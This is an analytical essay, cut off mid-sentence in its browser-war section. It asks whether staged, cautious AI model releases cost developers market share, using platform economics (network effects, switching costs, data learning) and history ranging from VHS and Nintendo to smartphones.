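# Whether cautious release strategies cede markets to faster, less careful developers

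## Staged release and the claim that it costs market share

Staged release means making an AI model available in steps, to wider groups or with fewer limits over time, so that its developer can find and reduce harms before everyone has it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made the term familiar in 2019, when it published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. Most leading commercial models now run only on their developers' servers, so developers usually stage a release by adding groups of customers or switching on functions one after another.

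The usual objection to staged release is that while a careful developer waits, a less careful one signs up the customers. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to delay the broad launch of its model GPT-5.6. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, responded that restricting the most advanced American models would undercut the country's strategy for winning a global race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. Some people at the careful companies make much the same argument. Semafor reported that when Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, dropped a promise to pause development under certain conditions, one of its executives said unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors "blazing ahead". In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework to slow AI down.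 According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing alone.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company aims to show that a developer can build carefully and still succeed commercially. By June 2026 Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), which attributed the lead largely to an early focus on business customers. Anthropic's success shows that care and growth can go together, but it is weak evidence that care causes growth. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He has an interest in telling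 the story this way, but if his account is even roughly right, the two camps agree that care has a commercial cost and disagree about how large it is and how long it lasts.

### From internal use to open weights

Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, created the best-known classification of release options. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places the generative systems of 2018 to 2022 on a six-level scale from fully closed to fully open. A slightly different division into five steps is more useful for a question about markets, because each step changes who can become a customer.

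At the first step of a staged release, the developer uses the model only inside the company. It gives up all sales from the model and nearly all outside scrutiny, but it can still use the model for its own work. According to Axios, Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, so an unreleased model may still speed up work on its successor.

The second step is a preview for selected partners. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos, a model with powerful cybersecurity skills, and OpenAI followed in June with GPT-5.6, according to The Information. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) put the OpenAI group at around 20 partners, each approved by the government. A preview gives the developer reports from skilled outsiders while there is still time to act on them. But the developer gives up almost the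 whole paying market while the preview lasts, and firms that were not selected have a reason to look elsewhere.

At the third step, anyone may apply for access, and the developer checks who the applicants are and what they want the model for. Solaiman calls this gating, and points out that approved users can share their screens or passwords with people the developer would have refused. The developer needs staff to do the screening, and it loses both the customers it rejects and a probably larger group who never bother to fill in the form.

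The fourth step is general availability with safeguards. Any customer can use the model through an app or an API (an interface that lets the customer's own software send requests to the developer's servers). The developer can no longer choose its users in advance, but it can still watch for abuse, cap usage and cut people off. Researchers call this structured access, a term that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits to Toby Shevlane. Filters will block some legitimate requests along with the harmful ones, so this step also has a commercial cost, though a smaller one. Some risk remains, because attackers can do damage just by sending queries.

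The last option is open weights, where the developer publishes the model's trained parameters and anyone can run and alter them. This gives the model the widest reach, but the developer can no longer track misuse or stop users from removing the content filters. The developer also loses its monopoly on selling access, because any company with enough hardware can host the model and charge for it. Solaiman notes that ordinary personal computers are unlikely to run the largest models.

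The main argument for staged release is that a developer can always expand access later, while withdrawing it is harder, and impossible once the weights are public. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) favors publishing research papers first, then offering an API, and releasing the weights once developers understand the safety questions better. The order doesn't always hold in practice. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers and planned to release the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

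### Five links in the claim

"Caution cedes the market" sounds like one proposition, but it needs at least five:

1. Care makes a release later or narrower.
2. A later or narrower release loses users.
3. The loss lasts.
4. The loss weakens the developer in the next round, through revenue, data or talent.
5. Developers foresee all this and cut back on care.

Each of the first four links can fail even if the earlier ones hold. A developer can be beaten to a launch and keep its users, lose users and win them back, or lose them permanently and still build the next year's best model. Someone who gives each of these links an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together only about a 41% chance.

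A launch can be late for reasons other than caution. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the research organisation GovAI of models that were released late or not at all in Europe, points to data protection rules as one barrier. In nine instances, it finds that the main cause appears to have had nothing to do with regulation. Safety testing can also overlap with other preparation for a launch. OpenAI spent several weeks attacking its own safeguards before the GPT-5.6 preview, and it is hard to know from outside how much of that time it would have needed anyway.

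The second link assumes that customers who can't get one model will take another, and that the careful developer loses share as a result. In a fast-growing market, however, the new product may mostly attract new users. Charles River Associates' *Three Bets on AIs Future* (2026) concludes from app-market data that rival launches of AI assistants appear to enlarge the whole market as well as redistribute it. The consultants doubt that this will continue once growth slows, so the answer may be different by 2030.

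Whether a loss of market share lasts depends on how hard it is for customers to switch back. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, told Axios that there had been "constant leapfrogging" among the AI companies. If he is right, a developer that falls behind will soon have another chance to take the lead.

The fourth link has more parts than the others, and they may move in different directions. Revenue pays for computing power, and a developer with fewer users earns less and sees less of how people use its models. Caution may help with recruitment, however. Amodei says that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, that many of them came because of some responsible practice, and that rival companies grew interested in the practice once candidates told them so. This is an employer's account of its own recruits, and it would be good to have figures. Developers also use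 models to build models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale as saying that the business will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over the work of improving AI. On that view, the danger is falling behind in research, and a late release causes that only if it leaves the developer short of money or people for research.

The fifth link differs from the other four because it only requires executives to believe them, whether or not they are true. A company that wrongly expects to lose customers will cut testing as fast as one that is right, and rivals who see this have more reason to do the same. So the claim that staged release costs market share could be false and still do harm if developers act on it.

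### Four kinds of caution

Much of the argument goes wrong earlier, by treating different restraints as one. On 30 November 2026 Amodei published the second of the two essays on pacing, and news reports led with different restraints. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) led with a halt to releases. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) and *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) led with a delay in training. Halting releases and delaying training act at different steps in the chain.

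When a developer chooses to hold back a finished model, rivals are free to launch in the meantime, so the market-share claim fits this case best. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei saying that Anthropic held Mythos back for four months. Such delays are hard to use as evidence, though, because companies choose when to wait. If they wait mostly when they are ahead and can wait safely, their delays will seem to sacrifice less market share than delay in general does.

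When a government orders a delay, the developer doesn't choose it, which removes some of that bias. In June 2026 a US directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI's case is less clear. It began GPT-5.6 with a limited preview at the government's request but described the step as voluntary, and Fortune (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's case at the time. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (Axios, 2026) reports that the broad release came 13 days after the preview began. If an order binds every American company equally, it needn't change their ranking among themselves, and the concern becomes losing market share to Chinese developers, whom it doesn't bind.

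Developers can also limit what a released model will do, or for whom. The model arrives on time, but some customers can't use it as they wish. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to drop the company's technology, and OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks within hours. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reported that Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days. The refusal therefore lost Anthropic one very large customer to a rival and coincided with a rush of small ones. Anthropic warned investors in October that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

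The fourth kind is slower development, or pacing, in which the company delays building the more capable model. Anthropic delayed the pre-training of its next model (the long first phase, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data) by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). Pacing bypasses the links about users and acts directly on capability, so it is the kind most exposed to rivals who don't join in. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic had earlier said it expected to slow down if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. Mowshowitz took the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not pace alone, but a month later it did, though only by weeks.

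### Which market?

A developer's market position can mean its number of users, its share of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), its revenue, or how capable its best model is. A developer can lead on one of these measures and trail far behind on another.

Market share can look very different when measured in tokens than in money. OpenRouter passes customers' requests to models from many developers, and analysts like it because it publishes its traffic. The investor Tomasz Tunguz calculated that 84% of its tokens went to models below the state of the art, and that the six models carrying most of the traffic delivered 77% of the best performance at 2.5% of the price of Claude Fable 5 (Tunguz 2026). If, as a simplification, all of that 84% sold at the low price and the other 16% at Fable's, the cheaper models would have 84% of the tokens but about 12% of the revenue.

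Revenue is weak evidence about release strategy because many other things affect it. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the quarter before, which was a slowdown for the company. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to the quality of the models, even though it came just after the suspension of Fable 5. Users disliked several Claude releases, and OpenAI had an impressive competing model. A developer can also have a capable model without releasing it. When Anthropic revealed in April that Mythos had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, the model was not on sale.

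Share price, a fifth possible measure, is weak evidence about customers because it reflects investors' expectations of future profit. Anthropic's share price rose on the news of its November pause, but that was only one day's movement.

### Terms from platform economics

Economists who study platforms have long asked whether lost users come back, and they use several terms to discuss it. A platform is a product whose value depends partly on what others build on it or on who else uses it. A direct network effect makes a product more valuable to each user as more people use it, as with a telephone network. In an indirect network effect, more users attract more companies that make add-on products, and those products attract more users. A product's installed base is the users it already has. A market is tipping when one product's lead starts to reinforce itself. A switching cost is whatever a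 user loses in money, time or data by moving to a rival. Multihoming means using several competing products at the same time.

These terms apply unevenly to AI models. Unlike a telephone, a chatbot doesn't obviously get better when more people use it. Switching costs look more real, at least for businesses. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that a benchmark lead loses half its value in six to twelve months, but that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is so integrated into customers' systems for testing and shipping software that a better rival model would not displace it. If so, releasing a model late matters less than being late to integrate with customers' systems. Multihoming weakens this lock-in, and a service like OpenRouter makes it easy by letting a customer send one request to Claude and the next to a Chinese model from the same account.

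## Theory: when an early lead becomes permanent

In 1890 the economist Alfred Marshall speculated that if several firms each gain from growing larger, the market will go to "whatever firm first gets a good start". Economists then had no way to work out which firm that would be, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns*. Since the 1980s they have built models that follow the process step by step. In several of these models, a head start of a few months could become a permanent lead, but only under assumptions about buyers that fit some AI products much better than others.

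### A worked example

Suppose a user values a product at q + b·s, where q is the product's quality and s is the share of all users it already has. The strength of the network effect, b, is how much quality a user would give up to be on a product that everybody uses instead of one that nobody else uses. If an established product has 80% of users and a newcomer has none, the newcomer wins the next person to choose only if its quality is higher by more than 0.8b. If b is 5 points, the newcomer needs a lead of more than 4 points.

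If the technology improves by g points a month, the required lead of b·s points equals b·s/g months of technical progress. With b = 5, s = 0.8 and g = 1, that is four months. With b = 0.5, it is 0.4 months, or about 12 days.

Suppose the established developer releases a new model every four months, and a rival has equally good technology but no customers. If the rival launches on the last day of the cycle, the established model is almost four months old and the rival leads by almost four points. That lead is just too small in the market where b is 5. In the market where b is 0.5, the rival's lead is large enough from the thirteenth day of the cycle onwards.

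When a careful developer holds back a finished model, its public product falls g points further behind each month, and its rival's share rises as new users sign up. The lag ends on the day of release, but the rival's gain in share can last longer, so whether the loss is permanent depends on how large b·s is compared with g.

The example makes several simplifying assumptions. Its users consider only current market shares, although someone choosing a product for the next few years cares more about its future share. They face no switching costs. They also use one product at a time, whereas a user who keeps both loses no network benefit by trying the newcomer, and the only remaining hurdle is the price of a second subscription. Finally, they all have the same tastes, so at any given moment every new user chooses the same product.

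### Network effects and tipping

Most of this literature starts from a model in which expectations are central. In *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, the economists Katz and Shapiro (1985) assume that each person buys at most one brand and would pay r + v(y) for it. Here r is the product's value to that person by itself, which varies from person to person, and v(y) is the value of belonging to a network that the buyer expects to have y members. As y grows, v(y) rises by less and less. Buyers form expectations, firms decide how much to produce, and the outcome is an equilibrium only if the expectations come true.

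When the products can't work together, the same costs and tastes can lead to several outcomes. All the firms may sell equal amounts, some may sell nothing, or two may survive with unequal shares. A firm can dominate simply because buyers expect it to, since they will then pay more for its product.

Katz and Shapiro also work out when one firm could have the whole market. Let A be the most that any buyer would pay, above the cost of production, for the product by itself. The model has one potential buyer for each unit of willingness to pay, so A is also the number of people who would buy the product at cost for its own sake. One firm can have the whole market only if v(A), the value to each member of a network of A people, is at least as large as A. For a chatbot that summarises contracts, v(A) is probably far below A, so expectations alone couldn't hold the market for one firm. A service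 on which people's AI agents deal with one another might be different.

The model has only one period, so nobody in it can move early. In Arthur's (1983) *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two technologies, A and B. Half of buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Each buyer picks whichever technology is better for them at that moment and keeps it. If chance gives A a long enough lead, even buyers who naturally prefer B choose A, and so does everyone after them. Arthur proves that with steadily increasing returns, one technology eventually wins every new buyer with probability one, though nobody can predict which.

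Suppose that in this model each type's natural preference is worth ten extra adopters, so a lead of eleven locks in the market. If both technologies launch together, each wins half the time, and lock-in takes 121 adoptions on average. If B launches late and the first five buyers can choose only A, A's chance of winning rises to 73%. If B misses the first eleven buyers, it has lost for good. The effect of a delay depends only on how many people buy during it, relative to how strongly later buyers prefer the late product.

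Arthur's model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) is deliberately simple. Buyers can't wait, they ignore what later buyers will do, and nobody owns the technologies or cuts their prices. Arthur concludes that rational expectations about later buyers' choices can make lock-in worse. But the two technologies can share the market if the benefits of extra adoption eventually level off. The assumption that fits AI worst is that each buyer chooses only once, because customers who pay monthly can reconsider every month.

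Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner published two papers, in 1985 and 1986, on what happens when people reconsider their choice of product after it has an installed base. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer 2007), a long survey of the field, explains that the market can go wrong in either direction. Users may stay too long with the old product, which economists call excess inertia. Every user might gain if all of them moved, but whoever moves first loses the benefit of a shared network for a while, and if that loss is large enough nobody moves. Users may also leave too soon, which is called excess momentum, because the first people to move ignore the harm they do to those who stay behind with a shrinking network.

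People who say that caution cedes the market are in effect predicting that buyers will stick with the careless product once it is in place. Farrell and Klemperer give this some support in their survey, which finds that at given prices early buyers usually have more influence than later ones over which product everyone ends up with. They call this the New Hampshire Theorem, after the state whose early primary gives it extra weight in choosing US presidents.

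The survey also lists factors that can overcome inertia, including a product that is "ten times better", compatibility with the old product, and users who run both. Fast growth also helps, because existing users soon become a small share of all users. Large customers can lead a move too, since a company that transfers ten thousand staff at once takes much of its network along. AI products have had fast growth and large corporate customers, both of which favor a latecomer.

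Expectations may help a careful developer too. Farrell and Klemperer point out that buyers may stay loyal to a firm that could clearly improve its product a lot if it had to, even if it never does. A limited preview can show customers that a developer has this ability. When Anthropic revealed what Mythos could do in April 2026, it showed customers what they would eventually be able to buy, and some of them may have put off leaving. A developer that says nothing about its unreleased models gets no such benefit. But any company with a reputation for catching up can benefit from customers' expectations, including the careful developer's rivals.

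### Companies that build on a model

Katz and Shapiro had indirect network effects in mind, and Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole later built a theory of two-sided markets around them. In these markets, a firm has to attract two groups that each want access to the other. Farrell and Klemperer's examples include credit cards, newspapers and computer platforms. The firm sets the price for each group according to how strongly the other group responds, and often charges one group nothing or less than cost.

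For an AI developer, the second group is the companies that build products on its model. If they build on a rival's model while a careful developer is still testing, their customers go with them, and the next company to choose finds more tools and more experienced programmers for that model. People usually tell the story of the VHS and Betamax video formats this way, with film libraries in place of software.

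An early lead need not become permanent if builders can cheaply support both platforms, as software companies do when they adapt a program to a second operating system. Two-sided markets also don't always tip to one platform. Farrell and Klemperer describe models in which two platforms keep sharing the market because a buyer who switched to the larger one would slightly raise its ratio of buyers to sellers, and would dislike that more than they would enjoy the larger market.

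*Innovation, Openness & Platform Control* (Parker and Van Alstyne, 2013) describes a trade-off in how much a platform's owner should give away to attract outside developers. A closed platform lets the owner charge for access, while an open one lets developers build more on it, and some of what they build eventually benefits the owner. The owner also has to decide when to absorb other companies' additions into its own product. Doing so early destroys those companies' profits, while doing so late delays improvements that would help the whole platform grow.

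Staged release closes a platform for a time, while open weights leave it almost fully open. A preview for 20 partners therefore hurts a developer much more with builders than general availability with strict filters, because it shuts almost all of them out. But a rival that publishes its weights doesn't automatically win them. Parker and Van Alstyne found that builders can prefer a platform with an owner to an unmanaged open standard, even when the owner takes rights over what they make. The published version of the paper, *Innovation, Openness, and Platform Control* (2018), adds that the owner has to offer them more value than the open alternative does. So as free models improve, a careful developer must offer its builders more to keep them, and can't keep them waiting as long.

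Eisenmann, Parker and Van Alstyne (2008), in *Opening Platforms*, argue that proprietary and shared platforms both tend to move over time towards a mixed arrangement, in which control of the technology is centralised and several companies serve the users. An AI developer that keeps its weights private but lets several cloud companies sell access has roughly this arrangement, and it can keep its safeguards while reaching customers through all of those companies.

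### Switching costs

Where switching costs are high, companies compete hard for the first purchase and raise prices later, a pattern that Farrell and Klemperer call "bargain-then-ripoff". Their survey finds that switching costs affect a late entrant in two opposite ways. The entrant can easily win customers who haven't yet chosen, because an established firm that has to charge everyone the same price will be tempted to keep it high for its locked-in customers. But winning over those locked-in customers is hard, because the entrant must cut its price by the full switching cost of the most reluctant customer it wants. Those who do switch are often the least loyal, and so worth less.

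With switching costs alone, large shares tend to shrink and small ones to grow, so switching costs are an odd basis for predicting that a market will tip. They can even protect a careful developer, as the worked example shows once it includes existing customers.

Suppose two developers have equally good models and half the users each, in a market that grows by 5% a month, and one holds back its next model for two months. If existing users stay put and all new ones choose the rival, the rival ends up with about 55% of the market. Once the models are level again, the rival's larger base gives it an advantage of just under half a point with b at 5, and the careful developer needs a lead of two weeks' progress to make up for it. If there are no switching costs, existing users leave too. The rival then has every user, and the careful developer needs a lead of five months' progress to win them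 back. A developer with many settled customers can therefore survive a delay that might drive one with few out of the market, and the switching costs that hold its customers during the delay will also keep newcomers out.

A latecomer can also win customers by selling at a loss at first. In one of the models that Farrell and Klemperer describe, each firm will accept a first-period loss as large as the profit it expects from the same customers in the second. Suppose customers will later pay 12 for a product they have already adopted. Firm A has costs of 10 in the first period and 4 in the second, so it would charge as little as 2 to win them. Firm B has costs of 12 and then 1, so it would charge as little as 1, and it wins despite its higher first-period cost. Being late is like having a high first-period cost, because the developer has to compensate customers who could have had something sooner.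 It can afford to do so if its later product is good enough.

Farrell and Klemperer doubt that this usually works so neatly. Firms can't always foresee their later profits or borrow against them, and the resulting bias tends to favor established products. They worry more about markets with both switching costs and network effects. Switching costs discourage existing customers from moving, which makes it hard to enter on a large scale, and starting small is also hard because network effects make a small network not worth joining.

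Companies have some control over how high these barriers are. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks tend to oppose making products compatible, while firms with small ones tend to favor it, sometimes even when its costs to society exceed its benefits. The larger firm can block compatibility that requires a common standard by refusing to take part, but if an adapter is enough, the smaller firm can build one alone.

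AI itself may be making adapters cheap to build. Marro and Torr (2026), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, argue that software agents can now translate between services' data formats, or operate a website as a person would, so a company can no longer keep its users by refusing to connect to its rivals. On WebArena, which tests agents on website tasks, the best success rate rose from about 9% in March 2023 to nearly 72% in January 2026, compared with 78% for people. If Marro and Torr are right, a customer who left during a delay will find it easier to come back. However, they warn of a new kind of lock-in around particular agent frameworks, which are often sold by the model developers themselves. Their argument is about online services in general, so it gives a reason to expect lower switching costs between AI models but doesn't measure them.

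### Learning from users' data

Many people in the industry would say that the models above leave out the main advantage of being early, which is data. More users produce more data, the data improve the product, and the better product attracts more users. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Private or Public*, build this loop into a model of the market for language models, and the model produces tipping. But they assume that a developer's data grow with its users and help the developer, and they measure neither effect.

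*Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of learning from customer data. In across-user learning, a firm pools data from different customers to improve the product for all of them. For example, a developer might use failed coding sessions to train a better coding model. In within-user learning, the firm uses a customer's own history to serve that customer better, as when an assistant remembers how someone likes their reports written.

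Only across-user learning works like a network effect. Oxera's *Data enabled learning* (2021), in which the two economists set out the policy lessons, explains that what the firm learns from some users has to give other users a better experience. Within-user learning is more like a switching cost. A customer loses something by leaving, but a new customer doesn't benefit from others having stayed. The first weeks of use are therefore valuable to a developer, but they don't help it attract people who have yet to choose.

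Hagiu and Wright argue in the same article that people who confuse data learning with ordinary network effects exaggerate lock-in. In Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge*, Hagiu calls the belief that customer data gives a firm an unbeatable edge "usually wrong".

One reason is the shape of the learning curve. Suppose each doubling of a developer's data adds half a point of quality, and a careless developer starts collecting data three months before a careful one. If the two have equal use from then on, the careless developer has four times as much data a month after the careful one arrives. Those two doublings add one point, or a month of progress at g = 1. After a year, the careless developer has fifteen months of data against twelve, about a third of a doubling, and its lead is five days of progress. The gap closes because the early data become a smaller share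 of the total.

The gap between an early developer and a later rival need not close if the early developer's better product keeps drawing more users, since the ratio of its data to the rival's then stays high or grows. The result depends on whether users notice a small difference in quality and choose accordingly, and on how soon extra data stop helping. Hagiu and Wright's 2023 paper adds customers' beliefs as a factor, because people may choose the product they expect to improve most.

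### When a delay would lose the market for good

A careful developer that released weeks or months late would lose the market permanently if the following five conditions all held. If any one of them did not hold, the developer could still regain the market.

1. Many customers choose during the delay, and they choose a rival instead of waiting. If so, the careful developer's share should fall while the delay lasts, by more than it was already falling. In a fast-growing market a fall in share may hide a rise in users, so both figures matter.

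2. The rival's new customers make its product more attractive to the next ones, through direct network effects, add-on products or across-user learning. Of two products with similar quality and price, the one with more users should then keep winning a larger share of new users. If new users divide about evenly, or favor the smaller product, the lead isn't feeding itself.

3. Customers and builders settle on one product. Few customers should pay for two, and few companies should build on more than one developer's models. Where using several is common, losing a launch means losing some of a customer's spending for a time, and the account stays open.

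4. The pull of the rival's base is worth more months of progress than the careful developer can gain with a new release. This is b·s/g again, with the cost of switching added for customers who have already chosen. Nobody can observe b directly, but if it is large, a clearly better model should fail to win users back within one or two rounds of releases. If shares move within weeks of each launch, it is small.

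5. The careful developer can't pay customers to return, and they don't expect it to recover. A company that has money for price cuts and a stronger model visibly on the way can break this condition even when the other four hold. One that is short of cash, or whose plans customers can't see, probably can't.

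## Case histories of past platform contests

Contests between video formats, game consoles, phones, browsers and encyclopedias have run long enough to produce winners. For each contest, this table shows which of the main rivals released first, which was more careful or controlling, which was more open, and which won on each measure of the market.

| Contest | Earliest of the rivals | More careful or controlling | More open | Who won what |
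|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home video, from 1975 | Sony (Betamax) | Sony, over licensing | JVC (VHS) | VHS won nearly all sales, but JVC earned little from it |
| Game consoles, from 1977 | Atari | Nintendo | Atari, against its will | Nintendo won sales and profit |
| Smartphones, from about 2000 | BlackBerry and Symbian | BlackBerry over security, Apple over apps | Android | Android won most phones, Apple most of the profit |
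| Web browsers, from 1994 | Netscape | Microsoft, over distribution | Netscape, later Chrome | Internet Explorer won usage, then lost it to Chrome |
| Online encyclopedias, from 2000 | Nupedia | Nupedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia won readers and writers |

### Betamax and VHS

Sony began selling its Betamax home video recorder in Japan in spring 1975. JVC, a much smaller company, followed with the incompatible VHS format in October 1976. According to *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992), Beta machines made up 61% of the two formats' output in 1976, 40% in 1978, 20% in 1984 and 0.3% in 1988. Although Beta's share fell, its production grew every year until 1984, from 20,000 machines to 6 million.

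Cusumano and colleagues trace the loss to how Sony treated other manufacturers. When Sony showed them its design in late 1974, they disliked the one-hour tape, but Sony had already begun tooling up its factories and couldn't easily change it. RCA, a leading American television maker, had tested 200 of its own recorders with customers and concluded that two hours was the minimum. Sony began working on a longer recording time. When Hitachi asked for a licence in July 1975, Sony refused because the machine wasn't yet perfected. It also wouldn't build recorders for other companies to sell under their own names.

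JVC supplied finished VHS recorders to partners that couldn't yet make them, and let partners help improve the standard. By early 1977 it had signed up Hitachi, Sharp, Mitsubishi and its parent company, Matsushita, and it later added most of the European brands. Matsushita built so many production lines that by 1978 the VHS companies had about two-thirds of Japan's capacity to make video recorders.

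Neither Sony nor JVC was clearly the careful one. Sony rushed to market with a tape that was too short, then became fussy about licensing. JVC held out for a two-hour tape, reached the market a year and a half after Sony, and won. But JVC's own allies overruled it on quality. In February 1977 RCA asked Matsushita for a recorder that could tape a whole football game, and 70 Matsushita engineers doubled the playing time to four hours in two months. JVC's staff thought this ruined the picture, and the company didn't sell a four-hour machine under its own name until July 1979. By then the deal between Matsushita and RCA had drawn several other American brands to VHS.

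VHS was already ahead of Beta in the late 1970s, when three-quarters of American VCR owners bought no recorded tapes. Renting films became widespread only in the mid-1980s, when the larger stock of VHS tapes drove Beta out of the market. Film libraries therefore added to a lead that VHS already had, contrary to the popular account that they decided the contest. Cusumano and colleagues think Beta would probably have lost in the long run anyway.

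Sony therefore had several years after losing its lead before the market fully tipped to VHS. During that time it matched most of its rivals' new features and often introduced them first, but this didn't help because it had too few allies to make and sell the machines. Sony began making VHS recorders in 1988. JVC won, but according to a teaching case from NYU Stern, it earned little on its investment because it had shared the technology so freely.

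### Atari and Nintendo

People cite Nintendo most often as the case in favor of control. Atari released its VCS console in 1977, a year after Fairchild sold the first console with interchangeable game cartridges. Atari meant to make the games itself, but in 1979 four of its programmers left to found Activision and publish games for the machine. Atari sued, and the settlement left other companies free to publish games for the console too, which gave Atari an open platform it had never wanted.

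By 1982 video games were a $2 billion industry, and in 1983 Atari lost $536 million, according to the technology blogger Farquhar. Kersley, in *The Strange and Surprising History of the 1983 Video Game Crash*, names the console makers' lack of control over who made games as one of the main causes. Farquhar also lists a flood of poor games from outside publishers, along with two of Atari's own releases, *Pac-Man* and *E.T.* Atari gave its programmer about five weeks to write *E.T.* so that it would be ready for Christmas 1982, and vetting outside publishers would not have prevented its release. Consoles were also losing customers to home computers, which could do more than play games.

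The software company BugSplat reports that in 1986 Nintendo's president, Hiroshi Yamauchi, blamed Atari's collapse on giving outside developers too much freedom. Nintendo put a lockout chip in its American console to block unauthorised cartridges, and gave approved games a seal of quality. Its licences limited each publisher to five games a year, kept those games off rival consoles for two years, and made Nintendo the manufacturer of every cartridge. By the end of the 1980s, Nintendo had well over three-quarters of American console sales.

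Nintendo's success in America is good evidence that a gatekeeper can win a market, but weaker evidence that vetting was the reason. Nintendo also led the market in Japan, where it had sold the same machine since 1983 as the Famicom, without a lockout chip. The licences kept out bad games, but they also kept good games away from competitors and earned Nintendo a margin on every cartridge. In America, the control may have mattered most to shopkeepers, who had been left with piles of unsold cartridges and didn't want any more.

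A later episode bears more directly on whether care about harm reduces sales. When the fighting game *Mortal Kombat* reached home consoles in September 1993, Nintendo insisted on replacing the blood with sweat and toning down the killings. Sega, its main rival, put an age rating on the box and let players unlock the gore with a code. Sega's version sold better, and Nintendo allowed the blood in the sequel a year later. By 1994 the American industry had set up a common rating system, which let every console maker sell violent games with a warning and removed most of the disadvantage of being strict.

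### BlackBerry, Symbian, iPhone and Android

Research In Motion launched the BlackBerry as an email pager in 1999, and phones running Symbian, the operating system that Nokia and other manufacturers shared, followed soon after. According to the research firm Gartner, Symbian had 64% of worldwide smartphone sales in 2007, and BlackBerry reached 20% in 2009. By 2014 Android had 81%, Apple 15% and BlackBerry less than 1%.

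BlackBerry was a careful company in the ordinary sense, and businesses and governments bought its phones for their secure email and long battery life. Its best-known attempt to move fast was the Storm, a touchscreen phone meant to answer the iPhone. *Losing the Signal* (2015), by the journalists Jacquie McNish and Sean Silcoff, describes how the company rushed the phone out in November 2008. The Storm was full of faults, and customers returned it in large numbers. BlackBerry suffered both from being slow to see what a phone with a proper web browser would do to its market and from rushing once it had seen.

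Apple released the iPhone in a way that was close to a staged release. It launched the phone in June 2007 without letting outside companies write programs that ran directly on it. That October Steve Jobs announced that a developers' kit would take until the following February, because Apple wanted to open the phone while protecting its users from viruses and attacks on their privacy. The App Store opened in July 2008, a little over a year after the phone, with about 500 apps, all reviewed by Apple. Symbian had let outsiders write programs for years and still lost those developers to Apple. Perhaps the delay did Apple little harm because developers didn't yet have another phone like the iPhone to build on.

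Android's first phone went on sale in October 2008. Google gave the system away to any manufacturer, let users install apps from outside its own store, and didn't have people review apps before publication until around 2015. As with VHS, many manufacturers sold the format in every country and at every price level, and Android phones came to outnumber their rivals by a wide margin. Most malicious software for phones also targeted Android, but this doesn't seem to have slowed its growth much.

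Although Android had several times as many users, Apple took 92% of the operating profit of the eight largest smartphone makers in the first quarter of 2015, according to the investment bank Canaccord Genuity. Losses at several of the other makers somewhat inflated that share, but the gap was real. Apple's users also spent more on apps, so many developers wrote for the iPhone first. A smaller, stricter platform can evidently stay relevant for more than a decade, provided that its customers spend more.

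Symbian's history is evidence against the idea that openness alone wins platform contests. Its owners published its source code in February 2010, and a year later Nokia announced that it would drop the system for Microsoft's.

### Netscape, Internet Explorer and Chrome

The browser contest is the best documented because the US government took Microsoft to court over it. Netscape released its Navigator browser in 1994 and quickly became the market leader. According to Microsoft's own estimates, cited in the court's findings of fact (U.S. Department of Justice, 2006), Navigator's share of browsing fell from above 80% in January 1996 to 55% in November 1997, while Internet Explorer's rose from about 5% to 36%. The two were roughly level by late summer 1998. Microsoft's economist disputed this with survey data in which Navigator had held steady at about 55% through much of 1997, but the judge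 gave those surveys no weight.

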